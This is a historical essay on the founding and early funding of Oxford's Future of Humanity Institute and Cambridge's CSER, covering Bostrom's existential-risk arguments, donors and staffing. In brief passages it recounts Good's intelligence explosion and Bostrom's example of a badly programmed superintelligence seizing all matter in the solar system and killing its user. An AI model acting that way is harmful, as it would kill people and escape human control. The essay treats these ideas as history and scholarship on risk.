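# The founding of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2005 to 2012

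## The subject before 2005 and the case for giving it an institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it ran until 2024. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Researchers at both centres studied dangers that could end human history or cause serious harm worldwide. These included nuclear war, engineered disease and AI risk, meaning the risk that highly capable AI systems cause a catastrophe on that scale. Most of these dangers already had specialists, but the founders held that they also formed a single subject and that a university ought to pay people to work on it.

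### Two sizes of catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope and intensity. A risk is personal, local or global in scope, depending on whether it threatens one person, a local group or all of humankind. Its intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from the harm or find ways to live with it, and "terminal" if the harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

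Global catastrophic risk is the wider class. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) used the term loosely for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and they gave examples to clarify it. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or causes 10 billion dollars in damage would not qualify. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars in losses would, even if some region escaped unharmed. They deliberately left the range between the two vague. Seth Baum's 2009 review of the volume summarized the definition as "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages", which is easier to use and slightly more definite than the editors' wording.

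Three cases show the difference between a global catastrophe and an existential one. The influenza of 1918 is on Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of disasters that killed more than 10 million people, so it was a global catastrophe, but it was not existential because humanity recovered. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could also kill more than 10 million people, but Bostrom ruled it out as an existential risk because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. A larger shock might destroy industrial civilisation and leave only scattered survivors. If their descendants rebuilt within a few centuries, the shock would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. But Bostrom wrote that they might fail because earlier generations have already used up much of the coal, oil and ore that a primitive society could easily reach. If they never rebuilt, the collapse would be existential,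 even if people went on living for a very long time.

Whether a disaster counts as existential therefore depends on its permanence, not on the number of dead. It also depends on what one takes humanity's "potential" to be. In 2002 Bostrom counted among the existential disasters a future in which people never become "posthuman", meaning beings with far greater capacities and far longer lives than ours. By that definition, a peaceful world that stayed at its present level of technology for ever would be an existential disaster. Yet he called wars and epidemics, the two deadliest kinds of event on record, "mere ripples" from the standpoint of the species as a whole. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object in *Endgame Philosophy* that he set the bar for existential disaster unnecessarily high.

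Bostrom's definition also makes risk relative to what people know at the time, which matters for AI. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but the test still counts as an existential risk because the evidence available then left some probability that it would. A danger can therefore count as an existential risk long before anyone can show that it is physically real.

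### Who had written on it

The people who reached this subject before 2005 came to it from unrelated fields, and for most of them it was a sideline.

The mathematician I. J. Good made an early argument about machines more intelligent than people. According to CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, he had trained at Cambridge, broken codes at Bletchley Park and made friends with Alan Turing. In 1965, while he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in the annual *Advances in Computers*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could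 design still better ones, producing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That condition is most of what later writers mean by AI risk, but Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper is about how brains might store meaning. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge brought new attention to the passage when he quoted it, including the condition, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

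The philosopher John Leslie devoted a book, *The End of the World* (1996), to human extinction. He surveyed the threats, discussed the ethics of extinction and defended the Doomsday argument. On this argument, each of us is like a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Being among the earliest would be surprising if there will be a vast number of humans, but unremarkable if humanity dies out fairly soon, so our early birth is some evidence for an early end. Bostrom thought that the argument might be sound in theory but that its conditions do not hold in our case, and he debated it in *Mind*, *Erkenntnis* and *Synthese*, all leading philosophy journals. This gave the subject a narrow foothold in respectable philosophy, since a philosopher could publish on the argument as a puzzle about evidence without taking a view on any actual danger. Bostrom and Cirkovic later thanked Leslie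 for stimulating their interest in extreme risk "many years ago".

Three better-known writers then took up the subject. In 2000 Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, caused a public row with "Why the future doesn't need us", an article in *Wired* magazine arguing that society should give up some lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Rees, already Astronomer Royal, wrote *Our Final Century* (2003). Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, applied cost-benefit analysis to rare disasters in *Catastrophe* (2004). Rees and Posner were highly respected, but for their work in cosmology and law.

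They did not put AI first either. In his foreword to the 2008 volume, Rees worried chiefly about climate, the loss of species, nuclear weapons and the power that new biology would give to small groups and lone fanatics. He gave AI two sentences, one of which echoed Good, and advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas from the fringe of science fiction. He also admitted that he had once thought such questions fit only for academics' spare moments. Bostrom had complained in 2002 that scholars had produced more work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks.

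### Where people discussed AI risk

Elsewhere, AI risk drew interest among transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. They argued about it on email lists, mainly the Extropians list and, from the early 2000s, SL4, which Eliezer Yudkowsky ran. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, also co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The founders at first hoped to build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, but they came to think that making one safe was the harder problem. By 2001 the institute's website carried a long document by Yudkowsky on "Friendly AI", and he later presented his argument in a chapter of the 2008 volume.

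Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale when he published *Existential Risks*, but he had tried out an earlier draft in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian group devoted to nanotechnology. In a note included in the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wondered whether the paper might become a white paper for the group. He instead published it in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal that had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The people he thanked for comments included Brian Atkins, another founder of the Singularity Institute.

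The references in the paper show how thin the academic literature on AI risk was. Bostrom cited eight works for his passage on badly programmed superintelligence. Three were books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The rest were Vinge's essay, an article of Bostrom's own in a journal of futures studies, a piece from the *Journal of Transhumanism*, a discussion from *Extropy Online* and Yudkowsky's web document. None had appeared in an AI or computer science journal. Bostrom also cited a paper from an academic AI symposium on how to avoid a robot takeover, but only in a footnote about open war between humans and robots, which he thought extremely unlikely.

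At this stage, Bostrom too saw AI as one danger among many. He listed ways intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. As an example of the last, he described a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Yet a few pages later he recommended developing superintelligence early, because we must face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with the other risks, above all nanotechnology, a position close to Good's in 1965.

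### Bostrom's priority argument

Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk outweighs nearly every other way of doing good. This is a much stronger claim than that extinction is worth some study, which many people would grant. He made the case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a seven-page article in the journal *Utilitas*, and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The argument's premises are as follows.

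1. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people could live in the future, and their lives would be worth living.
2. A good life counts for as much in the far future as it does today.
3. The value of an outcome grows with the number of good lives in it, without tailing off as the number rises.
4. An existential catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of those lives. A lesser disaster, or a delay, would forfeit only a small part.
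5. The worth of a chance of some good is the size of the good multiplied by the probability.

Therefore, even a very small reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe is worth more than very large ordinary benefits.

In 2003 Bostrom supported the first premise with astronomy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. His figure for minds that run on computers was much higher. Each star could power about 10^42 operations per second and a human brain needs perhaps 10^17, so the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated human lives each century.

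On the lower estimate, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for each second it delays settling the supercluster. Bostrom nevertheless argued that a utilitarian should care about safety first and speed hardly at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or slow down settlement by decades at most. If the future lasts just over a billion years, one percentage point of it is just over 10 million years. Reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gave. In 2002 he had already expressed this priority as a rule of thumb he named Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

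The example in the 2013 paper involves no space travel. It assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a figure Rees also used, and that it can sustain a billion people at a time. That gives 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of 100 years each. If a project lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, the reduction is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8. The project is then worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

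The arithmetic is right, so the conclusion depends on the premises. Bostrom conceded that some of these could be relaxed, but thought that a theory that gave a little less weight to each extra life, or discounted the future to "some degree", would reach the same conclusion. That seems fair for the first change: if each future life counted for one thousandth of a present one, the project would still be worth 100,000 lives. Discounting weakens his argument more than he allowed. At a steady rate of one per cent a year, similar to those economists use for ordinary public projects, a billion years of human life shrink to the equivalent of about a hundred years. The 10^16 lives become 10^9, and the project is worth ten lives. As Bostrom noted, most utilitarians reject a discount on well-being itself, but his conclusion still depends heavily on premise 2.

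### Objections and replies

Many philosophers would dispute premises 1 and 3, because nearly all of the lives in the sum belong to people who may never exist. On a *person-affecting* view, we have duties only to people who are alive now or who will live whatever we do, and we wrong nobody by failing to bring a merely possible person into being. Extinction is then bad because it kills the people alive at the time. If we count the six billion people of 2003 instead of 10^16, Bostrom's project is worth 60 lives rather than a hundred million, which is still good but no more than any decent hospital can achieve.

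Bostrom partly conceded this objection in *Astronomical Waste*. If nobody now alive will see the age of space settlement, he wrote, sudden extinction would deprive each living person of about 40 years of life, a disaster "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important but would not take priority over everything else. However, he argued that one should give at least a one per cent chance to a breakthrough, such as a cure for ageing, that would let some people now living reach the age of space settlement and enjoy it for perhaps billions of years. Given that chance, even a person-affecting utilitarian has an astronomical stake in survival. This reply will persuade only those who already take transhumanist forecasts seriously. As Bostrom acknowledged, it also changes the advice, because people who hope to be saved from old age have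 reason to want technology fast as well as safe.

Bostrom supplied the materials for a better reply in a footnote. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when, and so which children are born. Which individuals are alive a century from now therefore depends on what we do today, and a strict person-affecting view gives us almost no reason to spare them anything, including a ruined climate. People who find that unacceptable must let future people count somehow, and once they do, the large number of possible future people begins to matter again. The question remains open, however. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote in 2008 that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser one "depends very sensitively on controversial issues in value theory", above all how much weight to give possible future persons.

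A different worry about premise 5 is that if a chance of 10^-8 can outrank a million certain rescues, anyone who describes a large enough prize can justify almost any use of money, however slim the odds. Philosophers call an agent who reasons this way fanatical. The usual answer is that the probability of disaster is not small. Bostrom thought in 2002 that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. One project can remove only a tiny share of that risk, but people act on tiny chances of making a difference elsewhere, for instance when they vote. Rees compared the reasoning to buying insurance.

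This answers the objection that the subject is far-fetched, but it does not show that multiplication can be trusted at such extremes. Bostrom knew of a case where it breaks down. If our actions might affect an infinite number of people, every option has an infinite expected value, so expected value cannot be used to rank them. He set the possibility aside in 2003, and in 2008 he and Cirkovic still listed it as a threat to the kind of ethics the argument relies on.

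The objection that the estimates are unreliable seems the most damaging in practice. Bostrom offered the 25 per cent as his "subjective opinion" and his ranking of dangers as a basis for discussion. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency to work from. Even our long survival is weak evidence of safety, since observers can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived. Bostrom also suspected that fiction biases people towards believing scenarios that make good stories, which sudden extinction does not.

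He replied that precision is unnecessary, because so much is at stake that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were only about one per cent. That is a reasonable defence of *research*, but a much weaker defence of any particular measure, because the calculation in the 2013 paper assumes that the project lowers the risk. A project that is as likely to raise the risk by 10^-8 as to lower it by the same amount has no expected benefit, and people often disagree about whether a project would raise or lower the risk. For example, Bostrom advised getting superintelligence early, which could be the worst thing to do if AI is the greatest of the dangers.

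### What an institute could do about it

The case for an institute does not require the full priority argument. In the journal version of *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gave several reasons why ordinary arrangements fail with such risks, and only one depends on how much future generations count. Societies normally learn to manage a hazard by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from the first error. Institutions and habits developed in response to accidents, wars and epidemics may not fit a danger that nobody has ever seen happen. Safety from extinction is also a global public good, so markets and single governments tend to provide too little of it because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Someone who cares only about people now alive can accept all three of these reasons.

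Bostrom and Cirkovic added a reason to study the dangers together. Money and attention are limited, so someone has to compare the risks, and specialists in one danger are poorly placed to do that. A precaution against one risk may also increase another, which someone who studies only one will miss. Some of the problems of method, such as what our survival so far can tell us, belong to no particular science, and a philosopher with Bostrom's training could reasonably claim them.

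In a 2002 footnote, Bostrom wrote that a million dollars could "make a vast difference" to the amount of research on existential risks, while the same sum spent on world peace would have very little effect. On this reasoning, the field's neglect was a reason to fund it, because the first few salaries would buy more research than any later ones. This was a fairly good argument to put to a donor. When *Astronomical Waste* appeared, Bostrom was at Oxford on a British Academy postdoctoral award, which supported his own work but gave him no staff. The technology writer James Martin provided the money for an institute.

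## Finding a donor and a department at Oxford, 2004 to 2006

### James Martin and his gift

Martin made his fortune by explaining computers to businesses and governments. He was born in 1933 to working-class parents in Leicestershire and went from a grammar school to Keble College, Oxford, to read physics. According to MoneyWeek, he also sat in on philosophy lectures by Bertrand Russell and Isaiah Berlin. He joined IBM in 1959 and worked on airline reservation systems, then set up a consulting company and wrote more than 100 textbooks. *The Wired Society* (1977) described the rise of personal computers and the internet and made his name as a forecaster.

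The Los Angeles Times (2013) traced Martin's Oxford project to a lecture he gave in Hong Kong on 12 September 2001. He had revised the speech because of the attacks in the United States the day before, and was astonished when the first audience question was about an IBM operating system. He later said that this made him turn from the details of technology to human survival. Garner (2005) reported in *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* that the plan for a school came out of a meeting with John Hood in about 2002 in Bermuda, where Martin had a home. Hood acted on the idea as soon as he became Oxford's vice-chancellor.

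Martin first founded a single centre, the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, in 2004. In June 2005 he endowed the James Martin 21st Century School, which Oxford later renamed the Oxford Martin School. Press reports put the gift at £60 million, which *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) converted to $100 million, and later accounts put it at over £70 million. The university invested it to yield about £3 million a year in perpetuity, according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*. The only comparable sum the newspaper could find was £75 million from the Wolfson Foundation, spread over 40 years.

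Martin thought of the present century as a "make or break century", when many connected problems would become critical at the same time. He also believed that universities were badly organised to deal with them because researchers had become too specialised. Bostrom and Cirkovic later gave a similar reason for studying the great dangers together. At the launch, Martin spoke of problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", which a reader of Bostrom's papers might have taken for a definition of existential risk.

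But Martin was concerned with many more problems than Bostrom was. He talked to Garner mainly about climate change and how people would fill their time once automation had shortened the working week. The School's early aims also covered ageing, epidemics and inequality between countries. Bostrom had described epidemics as "mere ripples" for the species as a whole, so he and his donor both thought the century was dangerous but disagreed about which dangers came first.

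### How Bostrom reached him

Bostrom, a Swede, had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg before taking postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. He lectured at Yale from 2000 to 2002, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. He then came to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow.

Records from 2005 document Martin's gift, the School and FHI's first website, but how Bostrom became connected to the money is known mostly from people's memories. The journalist Tom Ough reconstructed the steps about twenty years later in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, partly from interviews with Bostrom. In Ough's account, Bostrom met Martin at some point in the early 2000s. He later learned through Julian Savulescu, a fellow Oxford philosopher who also worked on human enhancement, that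 Martin planned to fund future-minded research at the university. Bostrom hoped that the money could cover his own interests and made his case to the university's development office, which raises money from donors.

Savulescu was in a good position to know because he directed the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and had a project under the School. The University of Oxford's *Institute for Science and Ethics* dates that project to June 2005, the month Martin announced the gift.

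People at FHI also told a more colourful story, in which Bostrom was seated next to Martin at one of Oxford's dinners for its biggest donors and caught his interest. Ough calls this "FHI lore" and warns that the details are hazy. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, wrote the institute's own history, and his explanation of how FHI came about does not include a dinner. The dinner may well have happened, since Bostrom and Martin did know each other. But the rest of Ough's account explains the grant without it: a member of an Oxford faculty heard early about a gift to Oxford and asked the right office for a share.

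Martin remained interested after the grant. He featured Bostrom in a documentary he produced in 2006. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Martin also followed FHI's research closely and argued for the institute whenever he visited Oxford. When Martin died in 2013, FHI wrote that it owed its establishment to him.

### FHI's place in the School

An Oxford press officer told Guinnessy that the School was "a virtual school in a way", with no real central base. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a news item from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, describes the School as a hub with changeable spokes. The hub was to have a director, a small administrative staff and about ten fellows. The spokes were research institutes in different subjects, such as the Institute for the Future of the Mind under the neuroscientist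 Susan Greenfield, the Oxford Institute of Ageing and the Environmental Change Institute.

FHI became one of these institutes. Sandberg writes that its role was to look for long-term, overarching issues while the others worked on more specific topics. This suited Bostrom, because FHI could take up a question that belonged to no existing department. It also gave FHI a reason to exist alongside much larger groups with laboratories and field data, which it could not have competed with on their own subjects.

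However, under Ian Goldin, who became its director in 2006, the School expected each institute to answer the "so what?" question by explaining how its research could change anything in the world. If researchers had a good answer, the School would help them take it to policymakers in other countries. This test was demanding for a group that studied remote futures, but also useful, because Bostrom's case for the subject rested on the claim that research could lower the risks.

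The grant ran for three years, and FHI's supporters later joked about how long their "three-year project" had lasted. CORDIS reported that every institute except the James Martin Institute received three years of funding, on the basis of a project outline with clearly defined objectives, so the short term was not a sign that the School doubted Bostrom in particular. It let the School try an unusual institute and drop it if it failed, and it meant that Bostrom only had to persuade people that his idea deserved a trial.

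The three-year term also suited the work badly. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted people who could work where "there is not yet a very clear methodology", and such people cannot easily say in advance what they will have found after three years. He also could not offer them any security. The money was enough for only a few people, and the School was dividing its income among about ten institutes. But the School continued to support FHI directly until 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

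### Why a university

Bostrom could have worked outside a university. In 2004 he and the sociologist James Hughes founded a non-profit, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the Singularity Institute was by then working on AI risk independently of any university. A non-profit can hire whom it likes, choose its own subjects and spend money without a faculty's approval.

Martin's money largely determined where the institute would be based, because a group outside Oxford would have had no claim on the endowment. Garner reported in 2005 that Oxford was the only institution Martin had given to, and that he had considered where such work would go best. Martin had spent far more of his life in America than in Britain, but he expected an American university to look for technological solutions and wanted his researchers to study the human side as well.

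A university post also brought standing, which the subject badly lacked. In *Reinventing the future at Oxford*, a visitor from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting non-profit in California, described futures research as a field that almost anyone could enter. It had few core texts, few shared standards for judging work, and no clear career path. American programmes that trained futurists were mostly at minor institutions and had left little mark. Graduate students at the Martin School, by contrast, belonged to traditional departments, which the visitor expected to help their careers even if they worked on the future.

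The same reasoning applied with more force to existential risk. Yudkowsky's main work on AI safety was a document on his own institute's website, and an academic could ignore it without giving a reason. An Oxford address made an argument harder to dismiss unread, though it did not make the argument better. The mismatch between Oxford and the subject also attracted some attention. Urbanomic, the publisher of the journal *Collapse*, introduced an interview with Bostrom by remarking how surprising it was that Britain's most traditionalist university housed such an institute.

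Bostrom gave his own reason for basing FHI at Oxford in a poem he wrote about the institute in 2018. At Oxford, he wrote, "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". He also described how slow the place was, with its thousand meetings and thousand rules, and presented the shelter as a product of that slowness. He wrote the poem with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2005, but Sandberg makes a similar point. He writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Oxford could at least give it some prestige and a home.

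### Why the Philosophy Faculty

The School was a hub with little space of its own, so each of its institutes needed a home elsewhere in the university. The James Martin Institute was in the business school. FHI went to the Faculty of Philosophy, it seems mainly because Bostrom already belonged to it.

Philosophy also suited FHI because several of the institute's questions, such as how to weigh the interests of future people, belonged to academic philosophy, and leading journals had already published the debate over the doomsday argument. Such questions would have been less relevant to an engineering or computer science department.

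The faculty also housed groups friendly to FHI. One was the Uehiro Centre, founded in 2003, which shared its offices with FHI in Littlegate House on St Ebbe's Street. Sandberg describes FHI as incubating "inside and alongside" the centre for a long time, and Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who worked there, helped to set up FHI. Another was Savulescu's project under the School, the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences (BEP). In its first newsletter, BEP (2006) called FHI its "fellow James Martin Project at the Philosophy Faculty" and announced a joint launch conference for that October.

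The institute had three years of funding and hardly any staff, so these neighbours were very useful. They had an office, a seminar and an audience, and they thought it normal for philosophers to discuss what technology might do to people. But they were bioethicists, and their interests overlapped most with Bostrom's on human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's abilities above normal. He and Savulescu were already editing a book on it for Oxford University Press.

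The faculty was a less obvious home for the rest of FHI's planned work. Bostrom wanted a team from many disciplines, but Sandberg later wrote that it was nearly impossible to hire senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The arrangement worked while the institute was small, and relations with the faculty broke down only much later.

### The name and the first promises

Bostrom and Bradshaw-Martin chose the name together, and Sandberg's history includes a photograph of the notebook page on which she tried out candidates. "Future of Humanity" does not mention risk or extinction. Bostrom had defined "existential risk" in 2002, but few people outside his circle would have known the term. The broader name matched FHI's brief within the School and was very close to Martin's words at the launch. It also left Bostrom free to change direction without renaming the institute.

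The first announcement of the Future of Humanity Institute appeared on Bostrom's personal website while FHI's own site was under construction. The institute had yet to advertise its first posts, but it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It would combine science, philosophy and ethics, and look for points where "a moderate investment of resources could bring enormous benefits". In 2002, Bostrom had made much the same argument for funding research on existential risk.

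The announcement set out four research programmes:

| Programme | What FHI proposed to study |
|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks | The biggest threats to human survival, their probability, the methods for studying them and affordable ways to reduce them |
| Maximizing human potential | How medicine and technology could improve thinking, mood, lifespan and reproductive choices |
| Ethics and public perception of human enhancement | How people judge such changes, whether the judgments are justified and which biases affect them |
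| Impacts of future technologies and human transformation | The effects of radical technologies, the results of changing human nature, and arguments such as the doomsday argument |

Risk came first in the list, but two of the four programmes were about enhancement. The phrase "existential risk" does not appear in the announcement, although the first question under global catastrophic risks is about threats to the survival of the species. At the end, FHI promised to supply background missing from "bioethical and biopolitical discussions", so it presented its results as useful above all to people already working on the ethics of biology and medicine.

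The announcement mentions AI once, in one of its seventeen questions. Under the fourth programme, FHI asked how "radical technologies such as molecular manufacturing or artificial intelligence" would influence the human future. Molecular manufacturing, an advanced form of nanotechnology, comes first, and the question is about influence in general rather than danger. This is consistent with Bostrom's 2002 ranking of risks, which placed the misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war above badly programmed superintelligence. That ranking is a simpler explanation than the possibility that he played down AI to avoid alarming a cautious university.

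FHI's first progress report, its newsletter of April 2006, gave a rule for choosing research subjects rather than a list. In a passage quoted by Sandberg, Bostrom called the research agenda "opportunistic". The institute would work on questions that were open to analysis and where new insights would do most to improve humanity's ability to "navigate its future". Under this rule, FHI could put off an important question until somebody had an idea of how to make progress on it. AI risk was arguably such a question in 2006, and the rule allowed FHI to take it up later, once Bostrom thought he could say something rigorous about it.

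In its first year, FHI spent much of its time on problems similar to those studied by neighbouring research groups. In March 2006 it held a workshop on methods for "big issues for humanity", at which Savulescu spoke about applied ethics. It also shared a Tuesday afternoon graduate seminar with his programme, where visiting professors and students presented new papers. The topics that summer included the moral status of the embryo, cognitive enhancement, and neuroscience and moral psychology.

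## Keeping the Oxford institute paid and staffed, 2006 to 2012

FHI's first grant ran for three years, so Bostrom had to look for more money almost as soon as he had hired staff. The School extended the grant, and private donors and the European Union contributed more, but for most of this period he could pay only about three researchers besides himself. How he paid them also affected what they worked on.

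### The accounts

In a footnote to his history of the institute, Sandberg lists FHI's main sources of income up to 2016. The last column below gives each amount as a share of the total, £4.16 million.

| Source | Period | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006 to 2012 | £1.3m | 31% |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012 to 2014 | £1.2m | 29% |
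| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013 to 2016 | £0.9m | 22% |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76m | 18% |

Sandberg summarises the funding as 60 per cent from the School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors, which is consistent with the amounts he gives. He also mentions £225,000 that a private donor gave alongside the future technology programme, but does not make clear whether the £760,000 includes it. If it does not, the shares are 57, 21 and 22 per cent, still close to his summary.

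More than half of this money came after the years when FHI was struggling to establish itself. The School's first £1.3 million averages about £186,000 a year over the seven calendar years from 2006 to 2012, or about six per cent of the yield from Martin's endowment.

Figures for single years come from *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a web post in which Kaj Sotala (2011) tried to decide whether FHI or the Singularity Institute (SIAI) made better use of donations. Commenters copied numbers from FHI's own reports, and one put the salaries at about £50,000 for Bostrom and £45,000 for a research fellow. At those rates, a director and three fellows cost £185,000 a year, almost exactly the School's yearly grant, leaving nothing for workshops, travel or the university's charges.

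Donors made up the difference. FHI's budget was £203,665 in its first year and £263,113 in its second. In the year to September 2009, philanthropists gave about £231,000, which FHI described as roughly half its budget. This implies a total of around £462,000. One donor alone gave £161,308. Excluding a foundation's gift, individuals gave about £185,000 that year, a quarter of all the private individual donations Sandberg reports up to 2016. Because income was so uneven, Bostrom could hardly promise anyone a long-term post. Giving was also awkward for Americans, and one reader of Sotala's post gave up after finding that a donor in the United States had to pay a separate organisation and write in FHI's name.

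In March 2009 Martin offered the School another $50 million if other donors matched it. They did within about a year, and the School chose 19 projects from more than 35 applications. None of the 19 seems to have been FHI's. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* labels the new programmes and the newly funded projects at older ones, and FHI has neither label. According to Timelines Wiki, however, the matched money strengthened institutes like FHI.

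Oxford's publications leave some doubt about when the Oxford Martin School stopped supporting FHI. The School gives 2012 as the end of its direct funding, which matches the first row of the table. But FHI had secured a second grant in 2011 through the future technology programme, so it kept receiving money from the School until 2014. In *Ideas into Action*, its ten-year report from about 2015, the School still presented FHI as one of its institutes, although Goldin wrote in the introduction that many early programmes had become independently funded. The 2012 date therefore refers to the core grant, and a date of 2015 probably refers to the affiliation.

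### A director and three researchers

Bostrom knew Sandberg, a fellow Swede, from the Extropians list. Members of the Philosophy Faculty interviewed Sandberg in their Ryle Room. In Ough's account, he explained some neuroscience and told them he could also design websites. He started in January 2006, lodging with Bostrom in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. By March he had built a website for FHI's European project.

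Rebecca Roache, who worked on the ethics of enhancement, also joined in 2006. That December, Rafaela Hillerbrand came to study decisions under risk and Nicholas Shackel to work on theoretical ethics. With Sandberg, that makes four research fellows, but he remembers three salaried researchers. Perhaps someone else paid one of them, or the number varied.

According to Sandberg's interview, the appointment panels included faculty members from outside FHI, and a candidate's work had to make sense to them. Sandberg writes that this limited some of the institute's choices. He also complains that the university's rules made it impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background and, in some cases, practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. But existential risk had no established experts who could vouch for a candidate, so it was natural for the panels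 to apply the standards of the nearest discipline, philosophy.

In June 2010 FHI appointed Eric Mandelbaum from more than 170 applicants, a field it described as extremely strong. He was mainly a philosopher of mind, and one of his papers concerned John Locke's answer to the question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. He left in July 2011 for an ordinary philosophy job. A reader of Sotala's post cited him as an example of someone at FHI who was not much interested in existential risk.

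Bostrom could try people out because he offered them contracts of only two or three years. Sandberg says that dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, so a short contract was the only way to part with a researcher who did not fit. He guesses that over its lifetime the institute offered extensions to about 30 per cent of the people it hired. Carl Shulman, who wrote for the same blogs as several FHI researchers, estimated that every two or three appointments produced one person as useful as Sandberg or the philosopher Toby Ord. On either estimate, at least half the appointments disappointed. That was harder for FHI to absorb than for a large organisation, because each researcher was a third of the salaried team and a two-year post cost about $200,000 by Shulman's calculation, including benefits, office space and travel.

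Bostrom offered his researchers time in exchange for this insecurity. They did not have to teach, and he tried to keep administrative work away from them. He also appointed research associates whom FHI did not pay. Robin Hanson, for example, was paid by George Mason University, where he was an economist, and Ord was paid by an Oxford college.

The institute was sometimes barely staffed. Roache went on maternity leave for a year, and Mandelbaum had been in the job for only two months when FHI wrote its report on 2008 to 2010. Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff for half of that two-year period.

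### Paying for risk research with work on enhancement

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre formed the project's Oxford branch, which covered cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve memory, attention or reasoning. They held workshops on the subject in May 2006 and March 2007.

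Sandberg describes the project at some length, but he does not include its money in his accounts or explain why. The 60, 20 and 20 per cent are therefore shares of the income he lists, and FHI had at least one other source. FHI shared the project with the Uehiro Centre, so the grant may have gone through that centre's books, though that is a guess.

The ENHANCE grant required FHI's researchers to produce reports on enhancement, but it also let them spend some of their time, in what Sandberg calls a "protected space", on the questions they cared about most. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarly. Enhancement suited this because bioethicists already debated it in journals, whereas hardly any journal regularly published work on human extinction.

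The two kinds of work sometimes overlapped. In July 2006 Bostrom and Ord published "The Reversal Test", which argued that people who think it would be bad either to raise or to lower a human trait, such as intelligence, should explain why the present level is best. If they can't, they may be biased towards the way things are. The article was about enhancement, but a test for bias about unfamiliar changes was also useful to an institute that wanted better methods for thinking about the future.

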